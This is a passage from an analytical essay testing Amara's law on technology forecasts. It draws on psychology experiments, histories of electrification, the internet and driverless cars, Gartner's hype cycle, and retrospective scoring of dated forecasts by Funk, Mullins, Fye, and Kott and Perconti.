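In the first study by Quoidbach and colleagues, 7,519 people completed a short personality questionnaire. The researchers then randomly assigned them to complete it again either as they would have answered ten years earlier or as they expected to answer ten years later. They compared the change people predicted with the change reported by people ten years older. For example, they compared the forecasts of 30-year-olds with the recollections of 40-year-olds, since both describe the years between 30 and 40. The predicted change was smaller than the reported change. Further studies found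 the same for values and for preferences such as favourite foods and holidays.

In a smaller study, one group said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band perform in ten years' time. Another group said they would pay $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform now. The first group seemed to expect their taste to last longer than the second group's had.

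These comparisons do not follow anyone for ten years. The 40-year-olds were born a decade before the 30-year-olds, and may have lived through a more eventful period. They also relied on memory, and people who like to think they have improved may exaggerate how different they used to be. In that case the forecasts could be right and the recollections wrong. Quoidbach and colleagues answered this objection with data from an American survey that tested the same adults twice, about ten years apart. The measured change was close to what participants in their own study remembered, and larger than what other participants predicted. This does not fully settle the matter, because two tests taken years apart will differ somewhat by chance.

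Another problem is that the researchers counted the size of a change and ignored its direction. Suppose a person who scores 4 on a scale from 1 to 7 believes that in ten years the score is equally likely to be 3 or 5. That person expects to change by one point, but the best single answer is 4, which counts as a prediction of no change. Some of the apparent illusion may come from people who expect to change but don't know in which direction.

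### Carrying the results over to technology

The planning fallacy can make near forecasts too high and growth bias can make distant ones too low, which together would produce the pattern Amara's law describes. Suppose a company expects to launch a product in year 1 with a million users and to gain a million more each year. It actually launches in year 3 with a million users, and the number then doubles every year. In year 4 the company has 2 million users against a forecast of 4 million, and in year 6 it has 8 million against a forecast of 6 million. But if the launch slips to year 8, the company has only 4 million users in year 10 against a forecast of 10 million. Whether a ten-year forecast is too high or too low therefore depends on the length of the delay and the rate of growth, which these experiments can't establish.

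Both biases can affect short-run and long-run forecasts, though the argument relies on underestimated delays in the short run and growth bias in the long run. The students' theses took about 1.6 times as long as they had predicted. If a ten-year project overran in the same proportion, it would take more than sixteen years, so the long-range forecast would be too early. In 1979, Douglas Hofstadter noted that people had once forecast a computer world chess champion within ten years, but ten years later the goal still seemed more than ten years away. Growth bias depends on how many times a quantity doubles, not on the number of years. If a quantity grows by 7% a year, extending its initial growth in a straight line gives a forecast only about 14% too low after ten years. If it doubles every two years, the same method gives about a sixth of the actual value.

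The planning fallacy concerns people's own projects, so it should affect engineers predicting when their own team will finish. An analyst or journalist predicting the same date is more like Buehler and colleagues' observers, who overestimated how long other people would take. On this evidence alone, outsiders could underestimate technological change in the short run, the opposite of what Amara's law claims.

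In the experiments on growth bias, people usually had 20 or 30 seconds for each answer, and Timmers and Wagenaar told their participants not to use formal mathematics. Professional forecasters, by contrast, can use a spreadsheet. According to earlier research that Lammers and colleagues cite, mathematical training does not remove the bias from quick judgements. It does, however, allow people to calculate instead of guessing. Some forecasters, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, also deliberately correct for linear thinking.

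A more basic difference is that the experimenters set the correct answer by telling people that nothing would stop the growth, whereas a technology may run out of customers or reach a physical limit. Schonger and Sele acknowledge that most exponential processes take place under some such limit, and that logistic models may suit the long run better. A person who has seen many trends level off may have good reason to guess low. The experimenters score that guess as a mistake, but it could be the best forecast for a technology that was about to slow down.

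The end of history illusion is the least useful of the three for this question, although only its experiments asked directly about change over ten years. Quoidbach and colleagues did not ask about one or two years, so they could not find out whether the error changes direction over longer periods. Personality also differs from computing power, where most forecasters at least know whether the figures are rising or falling. The closer parallel is with inventions that nobody has yet imagined, which forecasters may leave out for the same reason that people who cannot name a future taste predict their present one.

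No published experiment appears to have asked the same people for short-range and ten-year forecasts of the same technologies and then scored both. Such a study would need only a simple questionnaire, but it would take ten years. Researchers could get a faster answer by showing people old data on the cost or use of real technologies, with the names removed, and asking for the values two and ten years later. That would measure how people extend a trend, but not how their forecasts are affected by what they know about obstacles or what they hope to gain by predicting an early date.

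## Histories of particular technologies and the problem of choosing examples

Without such an experiment, people who defend Amara's law usually cite the history of technologies that did little for years and then changed the economy, most often electricity in factories and the commercial internet. But a slow start supports the short-run half of the law only if people at the time expected a faster one, so testing it requires comparing what happened with what people predicted.

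### Factory electrification

In the best-known account, "The Dynamo and the Computer", the economic historian Paul David (1990) compared computers with dynamos, the machines that generate electricity. According to HNN, a history website, light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. David adapted Solow's remark about computers, writing that people in 1900 might have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

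Factory electrification took roughly forty years to reach the halfway mark, according to Buteau's summary of David's research in *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*. Part of the reason was the way factories were built. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through belts, so owners stacked the work on several floors around it. An owner who replaced the engine with one large electric motor kept the same building and belts, and saved little. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work.

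David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that American manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital used to produce it for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Compounded, the gain was less than 35% over the thirty years and more than 60% over the following ten. Edquist and Henrekson (2006), in *Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth*, found a similarly long lag between invention and faster productivity growth for steam power and for information technology.

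This is good evidence that large effects can arrive decades after an invention, but weaker evidence about forecasts. David wrote that by 1900 farsighted engineers had imagined how electricity would transform factories, shops and homes. Those engineers did not underestimate the long run, and they overestimated the short run only if they expected the change to come soon. A forecaster in 1919 who projected the productivity growth rate of the previous thirty years would have made the opposite mistake, expecting a gain of about 10% by 1929, which was far too low. Anyone who extrapolates from the dip in the productivity J-curve can make this mistake, even without earlier excitement about the technology.

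David wanted to persuade economists that computers, too, would raise productivity after a delay. American output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year in the first half of the 1990s and about 2.5% a year from 1995 to 1998, so his forecast, based on the history of electricity, did well in this case.

### The commercial internet

The internet boom seems to fit Amara's law even better, because share prices show how excited investors were. The Nasdaq Composite, an index that included most of the new internet companies, passed 5,000 in March 2000. By October 2002 it had lost more than three-quarters of its value, and it did not return to its peak until 2015. Meanwhile people kept going online, and the internet became ordinary business infrastructure. In the usual account, investors in 2000 expected too much of the internet, and critics who dismissed it after the crash underestimated it.

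However, share prices are an awkward measure of short-run expectations. A young company that makes no money has value only because of profits expected many years away, so investors who paid too much for shares in 2000 were overestimating the long run, at least for the companies they could buy. Ten years after the peak, the index was still at less than half its highest value. Investors may also have been right about how widely people would use the internet but wrong about who would profit from it. Google, one of the biggest winners, did not sell shares to the public until 2004.

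The evidence for the later underestimate is thinner. In his Digitopoly column, Greenstein writes that after the fight over Napster, with the music industry's revenues falling and its lawsuits in the headlines, it would have been reasonable to conclude that people had exaggerated the impact of digital music, but he names nobody who made such a forecast. The written forecasts mentioned earlier do not show the pattern either. Gates's forecast of widespread effects within a decade was roughly right, and Krugman's was too low after only seven years. Two forecasts by famous people prove little, but neither overestimated change in the short run.

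### Driverless cars

Forecasts of driverless cars are easier to check because companies and newspapers gave dates. These are some of the best known from 2015 and 2016.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Horizon | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Guardian*, 2015 | From 2020, people will be permanent back-seat drivers | 5 years | Nearly everyone still drove in 2020 |
| Ford, August 2016 | A high-volume car with no steering wheel or pedals will be in a ride-hailing service in 2021 | 5 years | Ford launched no such car, and its self-driving partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
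| John Zimmer of Lyft, September 2016 | Driverless cars will provide most Lyft rides within five years | 5 years | Human drivers provided nearly all of them in 2021 |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, September 2016 | Private car ownership will all but end in major US cities by 2025 | 9 years | It did not |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, October 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | 1 year | Tesla did not make the trip by then |

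All five forecasts were too fast, but people remember them partly because they were wrong. A more modest forecast, such as one in 2016 that a company would be selling driverless rides by 2021, would have come true. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened rides with nobody at the wheel to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020. The forecasters in the table were wrong mainly about how widely people would use the cars or which company would succeed.

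By late 2026 Waymo's service was operating but still small. It had grown from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000, and from a couple of markets to 15, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026). That is about 70,000 rides a day, whereas in 2018 Waymo had announced plans for a fleet of up to 20,000 Jaguars that could provide a million a day in the early 2020s. Its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026 and were adding about 50 million each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, so Waymo's share was less than a hundredth of 1%.

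Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reported that Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, a record for the state, and that nearly half the miles it drove there were without a passenger.

The technology also still had limits. In November 2026 California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three had entered a construction zone, and the next day another tried to get round highway patrol cars deliberately slowing traffic, according to Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), a Bulgarian news report. FOX 13 News' *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities* noted that Waymo then stopped offering freeway rides in every market but continued testing on freeways with trained specialists. Waymo's own data show that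 its cars have 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers in the same areas, so the remaining difficulty seems to lie in unusual situations. Many forecasters got both the technology and the economics of driverless cars wrong, which does not fit Greenstein's view of early forecasts.

Driverless cars therefore support the short-run half of Amara's law, though nobody chose these forecasts at random. They do not yet support the long-run half. Rides grew tenfold in about two years, so some forecasts may eventually prove too slow, but Zimmer's forecast for 2025, made nine years earlier, still predicted far too much change. That counts against Gates's version of the law but fits Ridley's, in which the short run lasts longer.

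### Why successful examples mislead

Writers who pick examples from technologies that became enormously important, such as electricity and the internet, will find many people who expected less, whether or not forecasters are biased.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten inventions a one-in-ten chance of having a $100 billion market in twenty years, and otherwise no market at all. The expected market is $10 billion for each invention, or $100 billion for all ten. If one succeeds and nine fail, the forecast total is exactly right. But a historian who writes only about the success will find that the forecaster expected a tenth of what happened, and may cite this as proof that people underestimate the long run. The same historian would find nine overestimates by looking only at the failures.

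Using all ten inventions avoids the problem of selecting examples, but the result can still depend on the method. Nine out of ten forecasts were too high, yet adding up the money across all ten shows no error. The two methods can disagree because technologies differ so much in their eventual size.

Failures are harder to write about because they often have no clear end. Funk (2017) writes in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* that scientists conceived of nuclear fusion as a power source in the 1920s and that the most widely used reactor design dates from the 1950s, yet many people are still optimistic about it. Someone who predicted fusion power by 2000 expected it too soon, but the mistake is less memorable because fusion power has not succeeded since.

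A history can show that a technology disappointed people and later exceeded their expectations, and it can explain how this happened, as histories of electricity do by describing the layout of factories. Such histories can't establish how often this happens, which requires a list of technologies that somebody drew up before anyone knew the outcomes and that still includes the ones that failed.

### A list drawn up in advance

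Funk used the lists of "breakthrough technologies" that *MIT Technology Review* published in 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005. Each list contained ten technologies that the magazine's editors, after consulting experts, thought would "soon have a profound impact on the economy". Funk took this to mean that a successful choice should have a large market, so he looked up worldwide sales, mostly for 2015, in summaries of market research reports. When a technology's definition was unclear, he either used the larger market or left the technology out.

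Only four of the 40 technologies (10%) had sales above $10 billion. Data mining, which Funk counted as "big data", had more than $100 billion. The other three were smart electricity grids, biometrics and distributed storage. Another eight had between $1 billion and $10 billion, and 21 had less than $1 billion, including nanowires and a virus for mobile phones. Funk left out the remaining seven, including "universal translation" and "Bayesian machine learning", because the terms were too vague for anyone to measure a market. Without them, the success rate rises from 10% to 12%. The 2.5% figure in Funk's discussion is the share with sales above $100 billion.

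Sorting his results by year shows how the age of a list affected them.

| List | Years until 2015 | Technologies with a measurable market | Above $1 billion | Above $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 14 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 2003 | 12 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 2004 | 11 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 2005 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The oldest list did best and the newest worst, as one would expect if some of the technologies simply needed more time. With only eight or nine technologies in each row, the difference could also be chance. Funk argued that forecasts lose their usefulness beyond ten or fifteen years, so success after a longer wait would not make these forecasts useful. That may be true for someone deciding what to fund, but a test of Amara's law needs the longer wait, because a technology that looks overrated after fourteen years may not look so after thirty. Natural language processing, the field that later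 produced ChatGPT, was chosen in 2001 and had sales of between $1 billion and $5 billion when Funk checked.

Funk also listed eight technologies that passed $10 billion in sales by 2015 but never appeared on the magazine's lists. Smartphones were the largest at $400 billion, followed by cloud computing at $175 billion. He found these by reading the business press after they had succeeded, so they were selected for their success, unlike the 40. The magazine's editors could list only ten technologies a year, so leaving one off did not mean they expected it to fail.

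Even so, the two sets of results together suggest how Amara's law could seem true to people who lived through the period. Most of the technologies that experts named had little effect within ten to fourteen years, while others they had not named changed daily life. People would remember both the disappointment and the surprise, although no single technology had caused both.

Funk's explanation is that the editors relied on university researchers, who favoured fields of science over products. He noted that the four successes, like the eight omissions, depended on rapid improvements in electronics or the internet, and suggested that forecasters should follow those improvements instead. He noticed this pattern after the results were in, and proposed it as a hypothesis for others to test. As support, he cited a 2002 assessment of Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 forecasts for the year 2000.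 More than 40% of those forecasts were judged successful, and innovations with rapidly improving components scored best. The 40% is not comparable with Funk's own 10%, because he required $10 billion in sales for a success.

Market size is a crude measure of effect. A cheap vaccine can matter more than an expensive gadget, but the gadget is more likely to pass Funk's threshold. For medicine, there is a list of technologies that were named in advance. In *Past speculations of future health technologies*, Doos, Packer and colleagues (2017) collected the technologies predicted in 15 forecasting studies published between 1986 and 2010. They aimed to classify the predictions by type, purpose and timeframe, not to score them.

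### The hype cycle and its tests

Gartner's hype cycle, described earlier, is something like Amara's law drawn as a curve. After the "trough of disillusionment", the curve rises along a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity". Each year Gartner publishes a chart that places current technologies along the curve. The company says on its website that an innovation often takes three to five years to pass through the cycle, but that "some fall off along the way".

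The curve matches only part of the law. In the usual drawing, the plateau is well below the peak, so expectations never return to their early high. People underestimate the technology only in the trough. If the whole cycle takes three to five years, about a tenth as long as factory electrification took, it ends within what many people would call the short run.

In *Mastering the Hype Cycle*, two Gartner analysts claim to offer managers a proven way to anticipate innovation in their industry, according to the review *A model for picking technology winners?*. The technology writer David Gerard objects that Gartner's hype cycle curve is not based on empirical studies. He traces it to a magazine article by a writer named Fosdick, who admitted he had not quantified his observation. Gerard also notes that smartphones first appeared on Gartner's chart in 2006, already on the slope of enlightenment,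 without ever having been at the peak.

Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the cycle in Gartner's own technology databases and found "incongruences" with it. They still suggested that researchers look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within existing models of how technologies develop, without assuming that every technology goes through all of them. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013) examined internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity, and concluded that patterns of hype vary widely, though three cases are too few to show how common any pattern is.

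Venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed two decades of Gartner's annual hype cycle charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016). Of the technologies on the first chart, from 1995, object-oriented programming became so common that people stopped noticing it, while "emergent computing" disappeared. Speech recognition looked nearly ready but took decades longer to mature. According to a summary by TechRecipe, more than 200 technologies appeared on the charts, more than 50 of them only once. Of those that Gartner followed for several years, 20% vanished without becoming mainstream, including WiMAX, a wireless internet standard, and Linux on office computers.

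Mullany concluded that the median technology does not follow the hype cycle, and that people believe otherwise because their memories mislead them. His review has weaknesses, because Gartner's staff decided which technologies to include and where to put them, and a technology can leave the chart when they rename it or lose interest. But a Gartner analyst has acknowledged that some technologies enter the trough and never come out. Once the company removes them, the technologies left on the later part of the curve are the ones that recovered, and a reader who sees only the latest chart could easily conclude that recovery is normal.

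## Large collections of dated forecasts, scored afterwards

A scorer who checks every dated forecast in an old document against what happened counts the failures as well as the successes. American analysts at the Tauri Group, later renamed Bryce Space and Technology, did this in three studies between 2011 and 2018. Their first client was the US Department of Defense, which wanted to know how accurate past technology forecasts had been, as a baseline for judging new forecasting methods.

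### How the analysts scored a forecast

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, describes the procedure.

1. An analyst copies out each forecast that names an event, gives a time for it and is specific enough to check.
2. The analyst uses a fixed dictionary to turn vague words into numbers. "Soon" means within one to five years, for example, and "significant" growth means more than 15%.
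3. A researcher looks for at least two independent sources that show whether the event happened and, if so, in what year.
4. A senior analyst checks the evidence.
5. The forecast counts as a success if the event happened close enough to the forecast year. The permitted error, early or late, is 30% of the horizon.

A forecast made in 1990 that an event would happen in 2000 counted as successful if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. A forecast made in 1970 for the same year could be off by nine years, so it succeeded if the event happened between 1991 and 2009. When forecasters gave a range of years, the analysts used that range instead.

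A success rate alone does not test Amara's law, because forecasts that predicted a technology far too early and forecasts that predicted it far too late both count as failures. The analysts separately calculated the signed timing error, which shows the direction of the error.

### The first two studies

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reported the results of the 2011 study, which covered about 300 forecasts. Of the nine forecast attributes it compared, only method and horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, by Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory, gives the success rates as about 38% for horizons of up to ten years and 14% for horizons of 11 years or more. The longer-range forecasts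 did worse even though the 30% rule allowed them a larger error.

Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the time an event would take as to underestimate it. This even split is compatible with Amara's law because it combines short-range and long-range forecasts. If 60 of 100 short-range forecasts were too fast and 40 too slow, and the numbers were reversed for 100 long-range forecasts, both halves of the law would hold, but there would be 100 errors in each direction overall. Fye and colleagues also excluded forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, so their result does not cover the horizons at which Ridley expects forecasts to be too slow.

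In 2012 Carie Mullins extended the work in a report for the Office of the Secretary of Defense. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), a second-hand summary, reports that her study covered 300 documents, 2,279 forecasts and 1,055 verified outcomes. Short-range forecasts were again more accurate than longer-range ones, and forecasts based on numerical trends were more accurate than those based on opinion. Even with the larger sample, Mullins could not build a model that predicted a forecast's accuracy from its attributes.

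### Forecasts of ten years or more

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned the 2018 study to learn how far it could rely on long-range forecasts. It chose 17 well-known documents, including *The Limits to Growth* (1972) and *The Global 2000 Report to the President* (1980). Mullins dropped one because it only cited other people's forecasts. The other 16 contained 769 forecasts with horizons of ten years or more. Of these, 761 were specific enough to assess, and her team verified the outcome of 435. She then removed 12 with extreme errors, which left 423.

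The rules also excluded forecasts whose permitted period had not yet ended, so every forecast could prove too fast as well as too slow.

About a third of the forecasts succeeded, whatever their horizon.

| Horizon | Forecasts | Success rate | Success expected from a random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 47 | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 124 | 33% | 13–22% |
| Over 20 years | 252 | 37% | 23–38% |

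The last column comes from Mullins's model of an uninformed guess, in which an event is equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. A guess is more likely to succeed at longer horizons because the permitted error grows. Mullins compared every method with a single average figure of 21% and concluded that forecasts at all horizons beat guessing. On her more detailed figures, ten-year forecasts succeeded nearly three times as often as guesses, while forecasts of more than 20 years succeeded only slightly more often. The steady success rate also means that errors in years grew with the horizon, since a ten-year forecast had to be right to within three years and a thirty-year forecast only to within nine.

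Only 128 of the 435 verified forecasts, of which 37% succeeded, were about technology. Another 135 were about demographics and 91 about the economy, and the rest were about energy, natural resources and the environment. A forecast of a city's population in 2000 does not show whether people underestimate inventions, though it may be useful evidence about long-range forecasting in general.

Mullins concluded that long-term forecasts were equally likely to be too early or too late. She also plotted the signed error against the forecast horizon and found no trend. Her results support neither Gates's version of the law nor Ridley's, although only 47 forecasts had a horizon of exactly ten years.

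One other figure for ten-year forecasts comes from TechCast, a long-running forecasting project. Kott and Perconti report that TechCast put its average error at "+3/-1 years". If the plus sign means that events came later than forecast, TechCast tended to predict them too early. Kott and Perconti don't explain the sign, and TechCast assessed its own forecasts.

### Events that have not happened

Censoring can reverse the apparent direction of error in a whole set of forecasts.

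Suppose a panel makes ten forecasts in 1964, all for 1984. Five of the events happen early, in 1974, 1976, 1978, 1980 and 1982. The other five have still not happened in 2018, 34 years after the predicted date. A scorer who uses only the events that happened gets an average error of −6 years and concludes that the panel's dates were too late. But each of the other events is at least 34 years late, so the panel's dates were too early by an average of at least (5 × 34 − 30)/10, or 14 years, across all ten forecasts. A scorer who counts only the direction of the errors finds five dates too late and five too early.

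Mullins could calculate timing errors for 236 forecasts.

| Method | Verified forecasts | Events with a timing error | Average error (years) | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | 61 | 19 | −6.3 | −6.0 |
| Scenarios and gaming | 133 | 64 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Models | 109 | 63 | −1.4 | 0 |
| Qualitative trends | 37 | 25 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Quantitative trends | 80 | 52 | +0.6 | +1.75 |
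| Source analysis | 8 | 6 | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| Several methods | 7 | 7 | +0.9 | +0.5 |

Weighted by the number of events, the overall average is about one year too slow. But 187 of the 423 forecasts in her analysis have no recorded timing error. If the events in those forecasts come more than about fifteen months late on average, the average for the full set is too fast. An event forecast for 2000 that had still not happened in 2018 was already 18 years late.

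Counting how many forecasts erred in each direction is safer, and the medians limit how many can have been too slow. For example, if the median error for 63 forecasts from models is zero, at most 31 of those events came earlier than forecast. Adding up the limits for every method shows that at most 127 of the 423 forecasts (30%) were too slow. Forecasts that were too fast therefore outnumbered those that were too slow if about two-thirds of the 187 were too fast.

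Mullins did not look for a date when a forecaster expected a situation to continue and it didn't. NASA's *A Forecast of Space Technology 1980–2000*, from 1976, predicted that space missions would need to transmit at least 30% less data in 2000 than in 1974. Satellites sent back far more, so the forecast was wrong about the direction of change, and its timing hardly matters.

In most of the unrealised forecasts at the start of Mullins's data, NASA simply expected too much. Its forecasters thought that by 2000 it would be possible to build fully recycling life-support systems for large crews in space or on the Moon. They also expected satellites that could return ten trillion bits of images a day, and antennas 180 metres across for high-frequency signals. When Bryce's researchers checked in the 2010s, none of these existed in the form NASA had described. All the forecasts in the "qualitative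 trends" row come from this NASA document. The dated events fell about evenly before and after the forecast years, but another 11 forecasts had no dated event, so overall the document's forecasts tended to be too early.

Mullins's finding that the errors balance therefore applies only to events that happened. The even split that Fye and colleagues found probably has the same limitation, since Mullins took her statistical tests from the earlier studies. Her report gives timing errors by method, not by subject, so it doesn't show how closely the 128 technology forecasts follow the general pattern.

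### The twelve extreme errors

Mullins removed the 12 forecasts that missed by more than 23 years. Nine of them were too slow and three were too fast, so removing them took away evidence for the long-run half of Amara's law. Including them raises the average error from 1.0 to about 1.8 years too slow.

But five of the nine slow forecasts have errors longer than their own horizons, which means the "event" happened before anyone made the forecast. One made in 1964 for 1984 has an error of −42 years because Mullins dates the event to 1942. The forecast was that the military would use a lightweight, rocket-type weapon for individual soldiers, and her researchers matched it to the bazooka. The forecasters presumably had something more advanced in mind, as the researchers suspected. Without these five, restoring the remaining extreme errors changes the average by only about a tenth of a year.

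### RAND's panel of 1964

The only large error that supports the long-run half of Amara's law comes from expert forecasts, nearly all of which come from one document, Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). Gordon and Helmer wrote it for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that first served the Air Force. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a series of questionnaires and receive controlled feedback on the group's opinions between rounds. RAND developed the method in the 1950s and 1960s to correct weaknesses in forecasts by panels of experts, according to the National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010). About half of the experts in the 1964 study had no connection with RAND, and six were European.

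The events that happened came on average 6.3 years earlier than the experts had forecast. Amara's law predicts this for forecasts made decades ahead, but the average covers only 19 of about 60 events. With the extreme errors removed, 39 forecasts have no measured timing error. If the events in those forecasts are late by an average of just over three years, the panel as a whole expected events too early.

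Some of the 19 may have the same fault as the bazooka example. According to Mullins, the RAND study contained several forecasts of things that seemed to exist already. It predicted "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases for 2000. On a loose reading, this forecast was far too slow, because vaccines had provided such immunization since the early 1900s, but if the experts meant a single vaccine against all such diseases, it was too fast, because none exists yet.

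Only 17% of the expert forecasts succeeded under the 30% rule, below the 21% that Mullins expected from guessing. She still concluded that all seven methods beat a guess, because she tested whether each did significantly worse and none did. That result does not show that the experts did better than guessing. About a quarter of the expert forecasts were for more than 35 years ahead, and all of those failed.

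Fye and colleagues had earlier found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. The 2018 study was less favourable to experts. About a third of the events they forecast had happened, compared with about two-thirds of those forecast from quantitative trends. But almost all the expert forecasts came from a single panel, so the difference may only reflect what RAND asked about in 1964.

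### Forecasts with a common deadline

Other scorers have taken sets of forecasts for a single year and checked whether each technology existed by then. The best known example is the 2002 assessment that Funk cited, in which Richard Albright scored Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list of 100 innovations for 2000. According to Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016), eight judges with scientific and industrial backgrounds independently rated each forecast on a five-point scale. Ratings of 1 and 2 meant that the innovation had arrived, 3 that it had not happened yet, and 4 and 5 that the forecast was wrong. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 met that standard.

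The judges gave their best ratings to forecasts such as cheap, high-capacity communication, business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. They gave their worst ratings to forecasts of human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining and digging, and cheap ground-based defence against ballistic missiles.

Up to 55 of the 100 innovations had not arrived by 2000, so those forecasts were too fast over 33 years, although the judges disagreed about some of the vaguer ones. Albright did not record when the other 45 arrived, so those forecasts cannot be divided into accurate and too slow. Even if all 45 were too slow, they would not clearly outnumber the forecasts that were too fast. Kahn and Wiener also wrote that responsible people expected the innovations "usually long before" 2000, so some of the 45 may have arrived later than expected too.

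Kott and Perconti reached a much higher figure for military technology. They took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five 1990s sources, ranging from a formal report on future warfare to an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists then rated each forecast from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A technology counted as available if anyone in a technologically developed country had built and tested a complete system, was selling one, or was using one, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76, and 66 of the 81 forecasts scored at least 0.5.

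This is more than five times the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for long-range forecasts, but much of the gap may come from the scoring. Under the 30% rule, a 1996 forecast that a weapon would be available by 2020 could be off by about seven years, so it would fail if the weapon appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would score the same forecast as entirely true, despite it being fifteen years too slow, because they accepted any date up to 2020. Their method therefore can't detect the underestimation that Amara's law predicts for the long run.

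Only 15 of the 81 forecasts scored below 0.5, which sets an approximate upper limit on how many were too fast. Even that number may be too high, because Kott and Perconti published their assessment in 2018, when some of the technologies still had two years to arrive. They also reworded conditional forecasts, such as that a technology might be available if research went well, as plain statements that it would be.

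A few of the forecasts also contradicted each other. One source said that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms, while two others expected an airborne laser powerful enough to destroy an aircraft. Forecasts about electromagnetic guns conflicted too. At least two of the nine forecasts about direct-fire weapons therefore had to be wrong, and this group had the lowest average score, 0.50.

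Kott and Perconti also scored capability. They deliberately ignored how many weapons an army had bought, because that depends on budgets and wars as well as on technology. The high score they gave therefore fits Greenstein's view that early forecasts usually get the technology right, but it doesn't test his claim that such forecasts get adoption and effect wrong.

They consider it a more serious limitation that they counted only technologies somebody had forecast, a gap that every collection described here shares.

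A smaller study did include negative forecasts. As Kott and Perconti describe it, researchers in 1981 listed 18 possible developments in mental health care, and forecasters predicted that nine would happen within thirty years and nine would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions proved correct. If a development happens after forecasters said it would not, they clearly expected too little, so a larger study with this design could directly compare underestimates with overestimates.

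### Computing compared with physical technologies

In all these studies of technology, forecasts about computing and information were more accurate than the rest. Albright's judges rated about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communications as correct, but fewer than half of those in all other fields. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though their data did not show why. Kott and Perconti's average score was 0.87 for technologies that collect or process information and 0.65 for those with physical effects, such as guns, armour and vehicles.

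Albright suggested that forecasters in 1967 could already see computers steadily becoming more capable and cheaper, and only had to extend the trend. This agrees with the first two studies' finding that quantitative forecasts were the most accurate. Mining with nuclear explosives had no comparable record of steady improvement.

In Kott and Perconti's collection, forecasters expected too much of physical technologies more often than of information technologies, even at horizons of 20 to 30 years. Of the 43 physical forecasts, 13 scored below 0.5, compared with 2 of the 38 informational ones. Because the forecasts share a deadline, those that failed had usually predicted change too early. On their test, a gap this large would arise by chance about 0.4% of the time.

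Forecasts about computing were not necessarily well timed. A 1967 forecast that businesses everywhere would be using computers by 2000 was fairly safe, and it would have counted as correct even if the change had come by 1985. If the long-run half of Amara's law is true of any technology, it is probably true of computing, but confirming that would require a record of the year in which each forecast came true, which these scorers did not keep.

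### Why the direction of error remains uncertain

Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the 2018 study, concluded in an essay for Open Philanthropy that it is hard to learn much of value from old forecasting exercises. Among his reasons was the lack of a baseline, such as a poll of educated people at the time, without which nobody can tell whether a correct forecast was impressive or obvious. Without randomised trials, it is also hard to know whether quantitative methods improved forecasts or whether people merely used them for easier subjects. He also doubted that past exercises resemble the forecasts his own organisation makes. These problems concern accuracy more than direction, and none of them changes whether a particular forecast predicted change too early or too late.

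Muehlhauser found that nobody connected with even the most prominent long-range studies seemed to have gone back to check their forecasts. Without such checks, forecasters have weak incentives to be accurate. This could make their forecasts too early, as the argument about promoters suggests, but it does not distort the scoring.

Vague wording distorts the scoring. RAND's panel forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that, because the internet grew steadily, this came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands of people, millions or billions. The wording allows any of these readings, so a scorer who accepts thousands may conclude that the facility arrived earlier than forecast, while one who requires billions will conclude that it arrived much later. In Mullins's study, 41%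 of the verified forecasts needed at least a moderate amount of interpretation.

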